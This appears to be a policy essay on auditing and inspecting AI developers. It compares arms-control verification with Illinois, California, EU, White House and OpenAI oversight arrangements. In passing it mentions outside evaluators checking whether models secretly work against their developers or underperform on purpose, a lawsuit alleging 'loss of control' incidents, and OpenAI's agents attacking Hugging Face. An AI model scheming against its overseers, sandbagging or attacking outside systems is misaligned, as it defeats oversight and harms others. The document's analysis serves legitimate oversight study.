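Arms-control negotiators have allocated these rights in many ways. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They used the Uppsala database from which Wan and colleagues calculated their scores. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, analysed the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements.

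When only two countries sign a treaty, they nearly always inspect each other (58 of 61 verification mechanisms). In treaties with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty does the work in 26%, and an existing outside body does it in 21%. Part of the reason for using a separate body is practical, since a treaty with 190 members has almost 18,000 pairs of countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

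These institutions also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. The IAEA runs cameras and seals continuously at declared nuclear sites, and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 facilities. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a similar network that would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, with inspectors visiting when something looked wrong. They also propose that the treaty protect national technical means, such as a country's own satellites and sensors. In the database, all ten clauses that forbid interference with these are in two-country treaties, so a multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would be the first of its kind.

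Some treaties, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, also let a member that suspects another of a violation request a challenge inspection. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions are responsible for nine of the 13 challenge provisions, although they run 21% of all mechanisms. If each provision belongs to a separate mechanism, about 43% of the institutions' mechanisms allow challenges, compared with 5% of those in which countries inspect each other.

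Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to request a challenge inspection of another member, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states tend not to make a formal accusation when the suspect has a powerful patron. The accuser would risk a quarrel with that patron, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, nevertheless lists the power to hold challenge inspections as one of the powers that were crucial to the treaties' effectiveness. That power can deter cheating even if no one uses it. But we can't tell from a record of zero inspections whether the countries all complied or were all afraid to accuse one another.

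One remedy is to let inspections begin without an accuser. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty, would let an international agency inspect a suspected site whenever the agency had credible information, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as unusual, and they leave that calibration for later work. If the system checked 500 data centres a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would make about 60 unwarranted visits a year. Governments that dislike making accusations might then argue over the trigger instead.

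They also doubt that an AI inspectorate could hire the people it needs. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors' work would also be less routine. A chemist can test whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and might need to revise the procedure every 6 to 24 months as the technology changed.

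The database records what the treaties provide for, not how often each kind of inspector caught a violation, so it is better evidence of what governments have accepted than of what works. For the near term, Chennery and colleagues recommend that individual governments oversee the laboratories directly while they prepare an international inspectorate.

### Who holds the rights now

Governments have begun to do this, but they have given outsiders very different powers:

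| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who can demand more data | Who publishes the findings | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The auditor | The developer, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditor, if a developer hires one | No general right of access | No duty to publish the findings | None for going without an audit |
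| EU AI Office, enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Office | The AI Office, within confidentiality rules | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Left to the company and its auditor | Left to the company and its auditor | No public report required | None |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Agreed for each project | Agreed for each project | The assessors, subject to agreed redactions | None unless a regulator or court acts |

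Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of advanced AI developers. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its own premises.

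Under SB 315, auditors check whether the developer has complied with the act and with its own published safety framework. The developer writes that framework, including its danger thresholds. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer in the running example had a 50% threshold, ran its 200 tasks and reported 12%, without asking whether the tasks were good tests. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An ambitious auditor might argue that checking for such statements requires a new test. The act gives auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't specify whether these include the model.

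The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions. The attorney general can request a copy, but the same clause lets the developer redact that copy too. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. In the earlier deterrence example, a false report was worth $50 million to the developer, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, though bad publicity or several violations at once could add to its losses.

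The AI Office in Brussels has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. The European Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. By the same formula, that would deter the $50 million deception if the chance of detection were more than about one in 12. The powers mainly cover models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally may not be covered.

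California has concentrated on who may call themselves an auditor. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 2028. These organisations propose their own tests and methods when they apply, which could give them more control than an Illinois auditor has. But no developer has to hire one, and the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have some incentive to get an audit, because it counts as relevant evidence if someone sues them over harm from their AI, though it doesn't settle the case.

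AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register to conduct certain legal-compliance audits from 2029. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. This partly answers a question Desai (2026) raised in November about the White House accord, in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

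President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed that one-page accord on 29 September. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The auditors report to that committee, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

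According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed that each company would hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

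Anthropic and OpenAI went further in September and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI signed its first four agreements in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors may get source code, training data and unfinished models, which is far more access than most outside evaluators have had.

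None of these four assignments is to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could still be relevant to such a measurement, for instance by revealing that a model underperforms on purpose. The assessors depend on agreements with OpenAI for access, and can't fine the company or stop a release. Courts might do more, because a lawsuit can compel a company to hand over records that it would never offer an evaluator, though usually only after something has gone wrong. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

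### Do light regimes lead to stronger ones?

Supporters of light regimes expect them to build trust and train the people that a stricter system would need. Baker's history of nuclear inspections supports this view, because the inspections began weak and grew stronger. American state laws have also become stricter so far. California required disclosure in 2025, and within a year Illinois had added audits, a change that Cooley describes as a move from transparency to verification. OpenAI linked its four agreements to the White House accord, so the voluntary accord seems to have contributed to real access within two months. However, OpenAI was also under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

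Critics worry that light rules satisfy the demand for oversight and so delay stronger ones. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the accord came amid growing calls for regulation, and that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". SB 813 became weaker before it passed. An earlier version would have set up a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly, but the enacted law has no such commission. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

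The Biological Weapons Convention is the longest-running example of a regime whose oversight has remained light. But its annual declarations don't seem to have satisfied the demand for oversight, because members later negotiated the inspection protocol that the United States rejected. Bills also lose provisions for many reasons, and nobody knows whether a stricter SB 813 would have passed. None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the lighter measures.

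Nuclear inspections and European car testing both became stricter after outsiders exposed a failure. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union made road tests compulsory for new types of car from 2017 and later gave the European Commission power to check cars and fine manufacturers. European officials had been working on the road tests since 2011, so they had a method ready when the scandal broke. Their preparation supports the first view, but Volkswagen's diesels meanwhile kept passing the official tests until researchers tried them on the road.
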